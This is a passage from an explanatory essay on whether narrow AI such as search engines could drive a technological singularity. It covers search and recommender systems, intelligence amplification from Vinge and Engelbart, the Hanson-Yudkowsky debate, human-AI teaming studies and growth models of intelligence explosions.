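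The gains in recommendation quality were small. Of seven changes on one main part of YouTube, four measurably improved the site-wide metric, each by 0.05% or 0.06%. Gains of this size are still respectable for a mature system, and on average the agents' changes beat 64% of the launches people had made in the usual way over the previous six months. These are Google's own figures, and the paper does not name the metrics, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

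*EvoRec* (2026) makes the bolder claim that four language-model agents can keep improving a recommender "without human intervention". One agent does research, one writes code and one coordinates the process. The fourth periodically turns the record of past attempts into reusable skills, which can make the next round of work more effective.

Of the systems covered here, these come closest to a recommender that improves itself, but they give little support to the sufficiency claim, that narrow AI could bring about a singularity on its own. A language model much broader than the recommender did the engineering, and its breadth seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent found clearly worse training settings. The self-improvement loop is also incomplete, because recommending better videos does not make Gemini a better engineer.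 *EvoRec*'s growing library of skills partly makes up for this, but the agents still need a language model that can read and apply it.

### When language models entered search

The ranking system is still narrow AI, but the product around it is now much harder to classify.

Search engines first used language models to help rank pages. DeepRank uses BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, to help judge how well a page matches a query. BERT had learned from text on a huge range of subjects, but in search it produced more signals for ranking, which was still a narrow task. Nayak said that Google could break these signals down into parts that resembled its traditional signals, and that combining the old and new signals gave better results.

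In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, which appear at the top of the results page for some queries. As the US District Court for the District of Columbia explains, a language model writes each one by summarising the search results. The older stages of search still matter because they supply those results.

AI Mode goes further by letting people hold a conversation with the search engine. In *AI in Search*, published in May 2025, Google announced a custom version of Gemini 2.5 for AI Mode and AI Overviews in the United States. AI Mode breaks a question into subtopics and runs many searches, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". For example, a request for things to do in Edinburgh for friends who like food and music might become separate searches for restaurants, concerts and less familiar neighbourhoods.

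Google has since replaced the underlying models several times. In November 2025, it began automatically sending the hardest AI Mode questions to Gemini 3 Pro, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Now Powering Google AI Mode For Some Queries, Automatically* (2025). Gemini 3 became the default for AI Overviews in January 2026, according to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*. On 12 November 2026, Gemini 4 Hydrogen became the default in AI Mode worldwide. Search Engine Journal's *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* adds that Hydrogen also handles the hardest questions in AI Overviews, but that Google has not said which questions those are or what answers the rest. Google lists another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, for the toughest tasks, available to paying subscribers.

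Search products now also include research agents. Deep Search, which Google announced with the 2025 changes, can run hundreds of searches for one question and reason across the results. In May 2026 the company announced information agents that continuously monitor the web, for example for a suitable flat, and alert the user when something changes. *Google overhauls Search with new AI-powered interface* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Search would also be able to write small applications, such as a wedding planner, and phone some local businesses for the user. Google said AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users by then.

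"Google Search" now refers both to a system that orders web pages and to the much broader models on top of it, so calling all of it narrow AI would be misleading. If Gemini wrote a better ranking algorithm from inside Search, that would show what a broad model can do, not that page ranking could drive a singularity.

Broad models still depend on narrow search systems. On its own, a language model has no information about events after its training data end, and it sometimes produces false statements. Search engines can supply it with current pages to base its answers on, which reduces errors but does not eliminate them. Google does this for its Gemini app with FastSearch, which uses RankEmbed to find pages.

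For now, Google can update the two parts separately. It began a major update to its ranking on 10 November 2026, two days before Hydrogen became the default, and Search Engine Journal advised website owners to log both dates so they could tell the effects apart. The separation may not last, because Nayak said in January 2025 that Google was rethinking search from the ground up, including retrieval and ranking, with a more prominent role for large language models. One consideration was how long those models take to run.

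## Could people with search engines become the superhuman intelligence?

A search engine cannot choose a goal or plan an experiment, but the person using it can, so the two together form a system with general intelligence even though the machine is narrow. This is the strongest case for a singularity without strong AI, because the machine only has to make people much more capable. But the combination would also have to keep improving, and the human brain could limit how far it does.

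### Vinge's path through people

Vinge wrote in 1993 that computer networks and interfaces "seem more mundane than AI, yet they could lead to the Singularity". He called this path intelligence amplification, which means improving people's intellectual abilities by giving them better tools. In his view, every improvement in our ability to find information and pass it on is in some sense a gain over natural intelligence. He thought someone with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, even without a network connection.

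By this standard a search engine amplifies intelligence, but so does a telephone directory. The test score would show that a person with a search engine does better than the person alone, but not that the pair can go on to build a better pair, which an intelligence explosion requires.

Vinge expected amplifying human intelligence to be much easier than building AI, because human brains already contain solutions to the hardest problems. Engineers could add to a working mind without first finding out how it works. Several of his proposed projects treated people and machines as one unit. For example, he wanted chess tournaments to admit human-computer teams, and he suggested regarding a group of people on an office network as "a combination organism". He thought the Internet, as a combined human and machine tool, was progressing fastest.

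*Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008) separates an individual version of this idea from a collective one. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduces Vinge's five scenarios. In one, people enhance their own intelligence through closer interfaces with computers. In another, the Internet Scenario, humanity and its networks, computers and databases together become effective enough "to be considered a superhuman being". Search engines belong mainly in the Internet Scenario, because they connect one person's question with what somebody else has written without either person having to become more intelligent.

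It is hard to say when the Internet Scenario would have come true. Vinge (2005) called humanity as a whole "a greater-than-human source of wisdom", and in one sense he was clearly right, since no single person could design and build an airliner. But people were building airliners long before search engines existed. If collective ability is enough to make a superhuman being, then that being has existed for a long time, and its arrival did not start a singularity.

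In later notes for a talk, *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) described people plus the cloud as evidence of radical intellectual change, but added that even the best networks could connect only a few billion people, while machines had far more room to grow. That limit is now fairly close. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that about 6 billion people were online in 2025, out of roughly 8.2 billion. Connecting everyone else would increase the number of people online by little more than a third. After that, growth would have to come from machines or from each person becoming more capable.

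### Engelbart's tools for making tools

Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse, planned to make each person more capable. His report for the US Air Force, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), proposed using computers to help people understand and solve complex problems. He regarded a person as one part of a larger system that also includes language, tools, methods and training, so a change to any part can affect the whole. To show how much tools matter, he tied a brick to a pencil and measured how badly this "de-augmented" the writer.

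The part of Engelbart's plan most relevant to a singularity is what *Augmenting Human Intellect* calls its "basic regenerative feature". He wanted to help programmers first because they build the tools, and better tools would let them build still better ones. This feedback loop includes people and never requires general AI.

Engelbart got to try it at the Stanford Research Institute, where his team built a working system. In 1968 he showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. According to Knowledge Federation's *The Incredible History of Doug Engelbart*, when someone asked him in 2010 how much of his vision the world had implemented, he half-jokingly answered "3.6%".

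The computer scientist Alan Kay thought that Engelbart was trying to make a violin, and that most people don't want to learn the violin. Macroresilience's *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* (2013) calls this explanation convincing for the mass market, where ease of use, which Engelbart dismissed, matters most. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Engelbart's own team did learn to use his system and should have pulled ahead of everyone else if the loop was strong enough.

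### Could a toolmaker outrun the world?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008, in posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that privately uses its tools to improve those same tools, again and again, until it can take over most of the world's industries. He said tools have always helped to improve other tools, and this sometimes leads to a burst of mutual improvement. The bursts usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three in history had a large and lasting effect on the growth of the world economy.

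Engelbart came closer to running UberTool than anyone else Hanson knew of. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked what odds of "taking over the world" would have been reasonable for Engelbart's team, though he noted that Engelbart had never suggested it would. The team understood the century's most powerful invention years before most people did, but its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small insights accumulate slowly among a large community of builders and users. He doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

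Hanson intended this as an argument against sudden AI takeovers as well. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to race ahead if a small team with self-improving tools could not.

Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that the human brain in Engelbart's loop stayed the same. If Engelbart expected easier cutting and pasting to make a writer 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. Most of the work is thinking of good sentences and arguments, and no word processor can rewrite the parts of the brain that do it. Yudkowsky compared such a tool to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. A compiler run on its own code may become 50% faster, but only once, because the faster version is no better at finding further improvements.

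His second reason was that a small team gets most of its technology from outside. If it produces only 1% of the progress it uses, making it 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%.

The second reason applies to a company but not to civilisation as a whole, which produces all its own technology. A reader on Overcoming Bias argued that the Internet and Google already were the UberTool, since nobody could place two billion transistors on the next chip without using the current chips. Yudkowsky answered that humanity is indeed exploding relative to the rest of the biosphere, but that he wanted to know whether something could explode relative to human society. That is a fair question about AI, but the reader's loop, in which people use current chips to make the next ones, matters more for the sufficiency claim. Only Yudkowsky's first reason counts against that loop.

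That reason is weaker than it looks. The 20% and 2% figures are invented for illustration, and Yudkowsky admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper. More importantly, people can get much better at thinking while their brains stay biologically the same. A child who has learned Arabic numerals can do long division that a well-educated Roman would have struggled with. Engelbart was hoping for changes of this kind. In a passage that Nielsen (2015) quotes, he describes a whole way of life in which human intuition works alongside better concepts, notation, methods and machines, rather than "isolated clever tricks". Yudkowsky himself wrote in his next post that computers had not yet improved our thinking processes as much as the Scientific Revolution did, and that revolution didn't directly alter anyone's neurons either.

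So an unchanged brain doesn't put a fixed limit on what people can do, but it does make the loop slow. Someone has to invent each new method of thinking, and then millions of people have to learn it, which can take years of schooling. A new version of a search engine reaches all its users in a day. *Doug Engelbart, Human Systems, Tribes, and Collective Wisdom* reports a complaint that 99% of the work by Engelbart's followers went into the tools, although his vision required people to change. This is unsurprising, since tools are much easier to change than people.

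### Heylighen's global brain

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen proposed a version in which individuals don't have to improve, because the learning happens in the connections between them. A Medley of Potpourri (2025) traces the term "global brain" to a 1982 book by Peter Russell, and credits Heylighen and Johan Bollen with the first algorithms for making the web collectively intelligent, which date from 1996.

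Their algorithms treat links between web pages like connections between neurons, which grow stronger with use. If many readers go from a page about bees to one about flowers, and then to one about honey, the software strengthens the links they followed and the links in the opposite direction. It also adds a direct link from bees to honey. The web gradually reflects how its readers associate ideas, although none of them set out to organise it. Google does something similar when it counts which results people click after each query.

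In *Return to Eden?* (2015), Heylighen applied the idea to the singularity. He accepted that technology would produce an explosion in intelligence, but argued that it would be spread across all the people and machines on the Internet rather than concentrated in one AI system. A person would play roughly the same role in the global brain as a neuron does in an ordinary brain.

In *Excerpts from The Spike*, the writer Damien Broderick (2001) said that the world telephone network would never "wake up", however many switches it had, but that AI programs on very fast machines might. He was retelling a 1995 talk by Vinge, not replying to Heylighen, and the argument would only partly answer Heylighen. Heylighen's web changes as people use it, whereas the telephone network carries calls in the same way whatever people say on it. Heylighen's claim also requires only that the network solve problems,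 not that it become conscious.

A better objection is that the global brain's method never changes, as with retraining a ranking model. Stronger links help people find existing knowledge, and they may bring together two people who then discover something. But people still have to do any redesign, so they slow the global brain down just as they did Engelbart's team.

Broderick also discusses Dan Clemmensen's prediction that a person plus the Internet would become a self-improving superintelligence before 1 May 2006. In Clemmensen's scenario, a student connects a decision-support program to a store of knowledge about software and has the program improve itself. By six in the morning it is running across the whole web. Hanson called the idea "wishful thinking", because computers had been joining the Internet for years without any sign of a takeoff. The date passed without this happening. In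 the scenario, the student does very little once the process starts. His program has to be good at improving almost any software it encounters, so the scenario is fast because it assumes a program that is already superb at software engineering.

### What search does to memory

Vinge assumed that better access to information adds to what people already have in their heads. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner tested something close to this in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011). In one experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who expected the computer to save the statements later recalled fewer of them than those who expected it to erase them. In another experiment, people were better at remembering which folder held a statement than at remembering the statement itself.

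The paper's first experiment found that hard trivia questions made people slower to name the colour of computer-related words such as "Google", apparently because they were already thinking about looking up the answer. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, generally with much larger samples, and this was one of the eight in which they did not find the original effect. Schooler and Storm (2021) did reproduce the result about saving and erasing, but only when people had reason to trust that the computer would save their work.

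Forgetting what a computer has stored isn't necessarily a loss. Storm and Stone (2015) found that people who saved one file before studying a second remembered more of the second, presumably because the first no longer competed for their attention. Together, the studies suggest that people use their memory for other things when they can rely on a machine. This could make the person and machine more capable overall, but their abilities don't simply add up, because the person has less knowledge in memory than before. That matters for invention, since people can't notice a connection between two facts if they have learned neither.

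### Do people still add anything to the machine?

Chess players took up Vinge's suggestion. In 1998, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this time they drew 3–3. He thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with computers could matter more than either a strong player or a powerful machine.

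The advantage shrank as the programs improved. Chess engines now play far better than any human, so a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, whose main federation allows players to consult engines for days, nearly all games at the top level end in draws. People have very little to add when both sides play almost perfectly, though the draws don't quite prove that they add nothing, since any advantage would be hard to show.

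Chess might be a special case, but *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a wider range of tasks. It combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but fell short of whichever partner was better by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but clear difference. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, with people overruling the AI in some cases where it was right.

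When people were better than the AI, adding the AI usually helped. In a test of identifying birds from images, for example, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, but together they scored 90%. When the AI was better, adding people usually made the results worse. Combinations also did better at creating text, images and other content than at making decisions, although only about a tenth of the results concerned creative tasks. Most of the experiments predate the spread of large language models.

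Studies with newer AI have found much the same problem in medicine. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. The doctors scored 76% with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and 74% with conventional resources such as search engines and medical reference sites. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors using conventional resources. Bean and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 1,298 members of the public and ten medical scenarios. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Many users left out important details or didn't act on a correct suggestion. Better interfaces and training could probably fix some of this.

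The evidence from office work looks more encouraging. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, and found that one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. But they didn't test the AI by itself, so we can't tell how much of the result was due to the person.

### When only one partner improves

These experiments cover minutes or hours of work, while a singularity would depend on years of research, where people may have more to contribute. Still, they suggest that when the machine improves and the person doesn't, the two tend to make up for each other's weaknesses at first, but later the person mostly hinders the work.

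A chess engine can make its human partner unnecessary and still be narrow, because chess is a single task, but a machine that could do every part of research without people would hardly be narrow. With only a search engine, people still have to choose the problems, come up with explanations and notice when an experiment has gone wrong, and even instant search results won't make them do these things any faster.

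Vinge's 2010 notes paraphrase the writer David Brin, who imagined the computer as an extra layer of the brain that provides processing power, while the organic part provides desires and goals. If people contributed only the goals, their slow thinking would no longer limit the combined system. But the machine would then have to do all the other thinking, which would require strong AI.

Search engines can therefore help people do far more than they could unaided, and may speed up the invention of whatever comes next. On its own, this amplification looks more like Yudkowsky's compiler than Good's intelligence explosion. It is most likely to go further if better tools also lead people to better methods of thinking, as Engelbart wanted, but those methods would still spread only as fast as people can learn them.

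## What kind of feedback makes growth run away?

People have always used tools to make better tools, but Hanson pointed out that the resulting bursts of improvement usually end quickly. Whether growth runs away depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next, and the amount needed can be calculated with a short equation.

### The growth equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, or the ability of an AI system, and *t* is time. *dA/dt* is the speed at which *A* is rising. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *r* is the strength of the feedback. If *r* is 0, a higher *A* does not speed up progress. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* makes progress twice as fast, and if *r* is 2, four times as fast.

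Suppose *A* starts at 1, *k* is 0.1, and time runs in years.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* after 9 years | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| *A* after 9.9 years | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| First doubling takes | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5 years |
| Second doubling takes | 11.7 years | 6.9 years | 2.5 years |
| Third doubling takes | 16.6 years | 6.9 years | 1.25 years |

With *r* at 1, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. With *r* at 0.5, *A* never stops growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. With *r* at 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the doubling times of 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on add up to 10 years. *A* therefore passes every finite number before year 10. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and any *r* above 1 eventually leads to one in this equation.

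In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord starts from the same equation but doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. At some point the equation would stop describing the world, just as exponential growth stops describing a rabbit population when the grass runs out. But if *A* rose a millionfold before then, the equation would still have been a good guide to the growth that mattered.

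### What a better tool changes

Suppose that finding information takes up 20% of a research project, or 20 days out of 100. (This is a made-up figure, not a measurement.) A search engine that makes this part three times faster cuts it to about 7 days. The project now takes 87 days, so research has sped up by about 1.15 times. If the information arrives instantly, the project takes 80 days, and the speed-up is 1.25 times. No search engine can do better than that, because the other 80 days are a bottleneck. In general, if a tool makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, then

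$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

In the growth equation, instant search raises *k* from 0.1 to 0.125 and leaves *r* alone. What this does depends on the value *r* already had:

- If *r* is 0.5, growth jumps from 10% a year to 12.5%, but it is back to 10% after four years. Technology stays ahead of where it would have been, by up to 56% in the long run, while the growth rate drifts back towards its old path. This is a one-off speed-up.
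- If *r* is 1, growth stays at 12.5% a year instead of 10%. It is permanently faster, but it doesn't accelerate.
- If *r* is 2, the singularity comes in year 8 instead of year 10.

So a tool that only raises *k* can make an explosion happen sooner, but it can't cause one. If *r* is above 1 for some other reason, the contribution claim could be true of search engines even though the sufficiency claim is false.

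*k* may not be fixed, since search engines improve as technology improves. Better technology should lead to better search, faster research and still better technology, but this feedback weakens as search takes up less of the project. Once search takes one day instead of 20, all future improvements to search can shorten the project by at most one more day.

The same arithmetic applies to much more powerful tools. If machines did 90% of the work instantly, research would go at most 10 times as fast. Automating 99% would multiply that limit by 10 again, as large a gain as automating the first 90%.

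The calculation assumes, too rigidly, that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. Someone with instant search might take on a project nobody would have attempted before, such as checking half a million old papers for a forgotten compound. The tool would then be worth more than the time it saved. How much more depends on how well plentiful work can substitute for scarce work.

### Adding researchers

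Ideas may also get harder to find. The economist Charles Jones built this into a growth model in 1995, which Ord writes as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

*L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each one is. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because twice as many researchers make less than twice as many discoveries when some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

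If the number of researchers stays the same, the exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*, which is always below 1. Feedback from technology to research then can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones argued that modern economies had grown steadily because technology had also allowed the population to grow exponentially, and the larger population kept up the supply of ideas.

In this model a better search engine raises *δ*. A machine that could do a researcher's whole job would instead add to *L*, which is a very different thing, because *L* can then grow along with the technology. Suppose AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of computers *C*, and *A* measures how efficiently they use it. The amount of AI labour is *C* times *A*. Putting this in place of *L* gives

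$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

This is the original growth equation with *r* equal to 1 + *λ* − *β*, so growth runs away if *λ* is larger than *β*. If *λ* is 0.6, for example, there is a singularity when *β* is 0.4 and *r* is 1.2, but not when *β* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.8. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the first the supply of researchers grows fast enough to compensate.

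Ord points out that this is an explosion of efficiency. The computers run more and more copies of an AI researcher, but no copy has to be cleverer than the first. He treats the result as a rough lower bound, since the AI could also spend some of its effort on becoming more intelligent. The equation also leaves out people. If AI systems do most of the research but still need people for some of it, adding more AI labour may not help much.

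### Weak links

Economists handle the mixture of people and machines by dividing production into tasks. In a simple version, total output is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*Y<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of task *i* that gets done, and *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With two tasks and *σ* equal to one half, the formula becomes *Y* = 1 ÷ (1/*Y*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*Y*<sub>2</sub>). If people do one unit of each, output is 0.5. If a machine then does an infinite amount of the first task, output rises only to 1. Whenever *σ* is below 1, the scarcest task limits total output.

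Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this idea to research itself. They mostly assumed that *σ* is below 1, and the outcome then depends on how far automation goes:

- If machines take over some research tasks and then no more, the gain is usually one-off. People become the scarce input and hold back the rest.
- If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, growth can stay permanently higher. The same number of people crowd onto fewer and fewer tasks, so each task gets more attention.
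- If machines take over every research task, incomes can become infinite in finite time. This also requires that existing knowledge make new discoveries easier on balance. If ideas get harder to find fast enough, full automation doesn't lead to an explosion either.

The exception is when *σ* is exactly 1, so that enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another. Aghion and colleagues show that a singularity is then possible even if people still do much of the work. In one of their examples, machines do only half the tasks in production and half in research, and growth still explodes if output responds strongly enough to new ideas.

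The exception probably doesn't describe the real economy, though it would matter a great deal for narrow AI if it did. With *σ* at 1, making a single task infinitely productive would make total output infinite. Computers have brought calculation about as close to infinite productivity as any task could get. By Aghion and colleagues' count, calculation became about 100 billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate. That is much easier to explain if total output is limited by other tasks that improved more slowly.

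Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the scarce tasks "weak links" and try to measure how much they matter. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. If it became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, total output would rise by about 2% with *σ* at 0.5, and by less than 1% with their preferred value of 0.3. They also imagine infinite productivity in half of what workers are now paid to do, as a rough stand-in for all the work people could do remotely on a computer. That would raise output by only 18%.

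These results understate the gain in output because they assume "nothing else changed." A company with free software would move its programmers to other work, but the calculation leaves them idle. The results also depend heavily on *σ*. With *σ* at 0.75, the same change to computer work would more than triple output.

The longer-run results are more relevant to a singularity. If people always have to do 5% of tasks, infinite automation of the other 95% multiplies output by 20<sup>*σ*/(1−*σ*)</sup>, which is about 3.6 when *σ* is 0.3. After that, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. If the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, the outcome depends on how fast the machines improve.

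Jones and Tonetti also simulated how quickly this might happen. If machines improve at the rate they have in American business generally, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. They call their numbers preliminary, and they had to ask ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, so the dates deserve little weight. The slow start is more robust. In both simulations, automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation, but the weak links hold this loop back for decades.

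According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), economists and AI optimists differ largely because economists think weak links seriously constrain growth. Their disagreement is partly about AI, since someone who expects machines to do every task within ten years can fully accept the theory of weak links and still expect explosive growth.

### One general machine or many narrow ones?

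These models don't depend on whether one machine does all the tasks or a different machine does each. Jones and Tonetti give every task its own measure of machine productivity, and their historical examples include very narrow machines, such as combine harvesters and welding robots. If a thousand narrow systems together covered every task, the equations would produce the same explosive growth as they would with a single general AI. In that sense, the economics leaves open the claim that narrow AI is sufficient for a singularity.

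A very intelligent machine doesn't guarantee an explosion either. Aghion and colleagues consider a case in which an AI improves itself until its intelligence has no limit. If the economy still needs physical work, such as pouring concrete or running power stations, output doesn't automatically become limitless too. The AI would also have to find ways to improve the physical work, and natural laws limit how efficient a power station can become. Runaway growth therefore requires coverage, meaning that no essential task still depends on people or on something else that hardly improves.

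Search engines are very far from meeting the condition for runaway growth, because people still have to choose the questions. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, a routine calculation in statistics. A computer does it almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

The models may also be too favorable to narrow machines. They use a fixed list of tasks and leave out the effort of passing work from one task to the next. In a real laboratory, a failed experiment often creates a task that nobody had listed, such as finding out whether a freezer broke down over the weekend. Someone has to notice that the task exists before any narrow system can do it. If noticing and assigning such work also count as tasks, full coverage includes them, and they are among the hardest to imagine a narrow system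 doing.

### How long does each round take?

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but real feedback loops happen in rounds. A company trains an AI system, uses it to help design the next one, and gets no benefit from the new system until it works. Ord shows that improving in rounds makes a true singularity much harder to reach.

In the fastest case in the table above, *r* is 2. If the improvement arrives once a year instead of continuously, *A* rises each year by 0.1 times *A*². In year 10, when the continuous version becomes infinite, *A* is only about 6. By year 15 it is about 16,000, which is very fast growth, but *A* is still finite then and in every later year. Stronger feedback doesn't change this, because a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount, can't add up to infinity.

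The only way to get there is to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time, so the rounds have to get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If *T<sub>n</sub>* is the length of round *n*, his theorem says that there is a singularity if, and only if, both of these hold:

- The sum *T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>2</sub> + *T*<sub>3</sub> + … is finite.
- *A* grows without limit as the number of rounds increases.

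Rounds that last 1/2 of a year, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the first condition, because they add up to one year. Rounds that last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't meet it. They also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord describes a loop that multiplies *A* by 2<sup>*A*</sup> in every round, while the length of the rounds shrinks as 1/*n*. It grows extremely fast but never reaches a singularity. Another loop adds only 1/*n* to *A* in round *n*, but it does reach a singularity because its rounds shrink slightly faster, as 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup>. With these numbers, that would take about 100 times as long as the first round.

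In Chalmers's speed explosion, AI designs its own processors, and each doubling of their speed takes half as long as the last. If engineers had to spend a month, or even an hour, checking each new design, no round could be shorter than that, however fast the processors became. Infinitely many doublings would then take infinite time, so there would be no singularity.

A feedback loop that has to wait for people can't produce a mathematical singularity, but that limit alone doesn't prevent a historical one. Once the machine's share of the work takes almost no time, speed still doubles about once a month, which multiplies it roughly 4,000-fold a year. An economy that grew at that pace would easily meet Hanson's definition of a singularity.

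This example depends on the assumption that a month is always enough. That might be true if people only approve designs. But in a loop built around a search engine, people also do most of the thinking, and judging by Jones's model, they would need to do more of it for each further doubling. Rounds would then get longer, and growth would slow down well before infinite sums became relevant.

Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero even without people. An AI might rewrite the software around a language model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of the whole and soon run out of improvements. He therefore expects growth in any explosion to accelerate while machines replace people and generations get shorter, settle into a very fast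 exponential when generations can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

He doesn't think this makes the process safe. If AI only made research 10 times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year. By the bottleneck calculation, machines would have to do at least 90% of the work to produce that speedup.

A narrow system can even reach a true singularity in its own field without much changing in practice. Ord's example is a measure of reliability, the average time between failures. This average heads towards infinity as a system approaches getting every answer right, and becomes infinite when the system is perfect. If a search engine always put the best page first, the number of searches between mistakes would be infinite. A chart of that number would show a vertical line, even though the percentage of correct results had only risen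 to 100%.

### Do returns diminish too fast?

None of this establishes whether *r* is above 1 in reality. Thorstad argues that expecting an intelligence explosion requires unusually strong evidence, because the claim is unusually strong. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold before month 18, and becomes infinite in month 18. As a warning about such curves, Thorstad cites a 1960 forecast that fitted the history of world population so well that its authors extended it, which led them to a population that becomes infinite in 2026.

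His main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The first fish, near the surface, are easy to catch, but later ones take hours or days. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry put far more people and money into research. The productivity of that research fell by a factor of 18.

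The chip figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than they seem. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of the chips. Ideas were getting harder to find, but the return on extra effort was still very high. If the chips could have done the research themselves, they would have supplied far more effort than the next doubling needed.

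Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, made the general form of this argument in the comments on *Summary* (Harris, 2024), an outline of Thorstad's paper. He said standard growth models predict runaway growth even with strongly diminishing returns, if AI can do most economically useful tasks and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle. They were one of his five reasons for doubt, and he wanted an argument strong enough to outweigh them. He added that his paper was about intelligence, not the economy.

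The two disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both accept that returns diminish, and the equation shows that whether growth runs away depends on how fast. For the US economy as a whole, the evidence is discouraging. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) quotes an estimate that research productivity halves every 13 years, and a return of only 0.32 doublings of technology for each doubling of research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) found that growth could still explode, because AI workers would produce goods, including more AI workers, as well as ideas. The Foundation replies that the 0.32 figure is based on human researchers, and that it would probably fall towards zero if the number of researchers shot up.

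### Forethought's three loops

The case for an explosion is stronger for AI research than for the economy as a whole. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the research group Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops and estimates how likely each is to speed up by itself once AI runs it.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay in each round | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
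|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and other code | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to adapt factories and make enough chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots building the factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

They put the chance at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three. Their confidence in chip production rests on the argument that if robots can build everything needed to make robots, twice as many robots can build twice as many, and any improvement in the design makes output more than double. But the loops most likely to accelerate also take the longest to complete. On Ord's analysis, long rounds would delay very fast growth but not prevent it.

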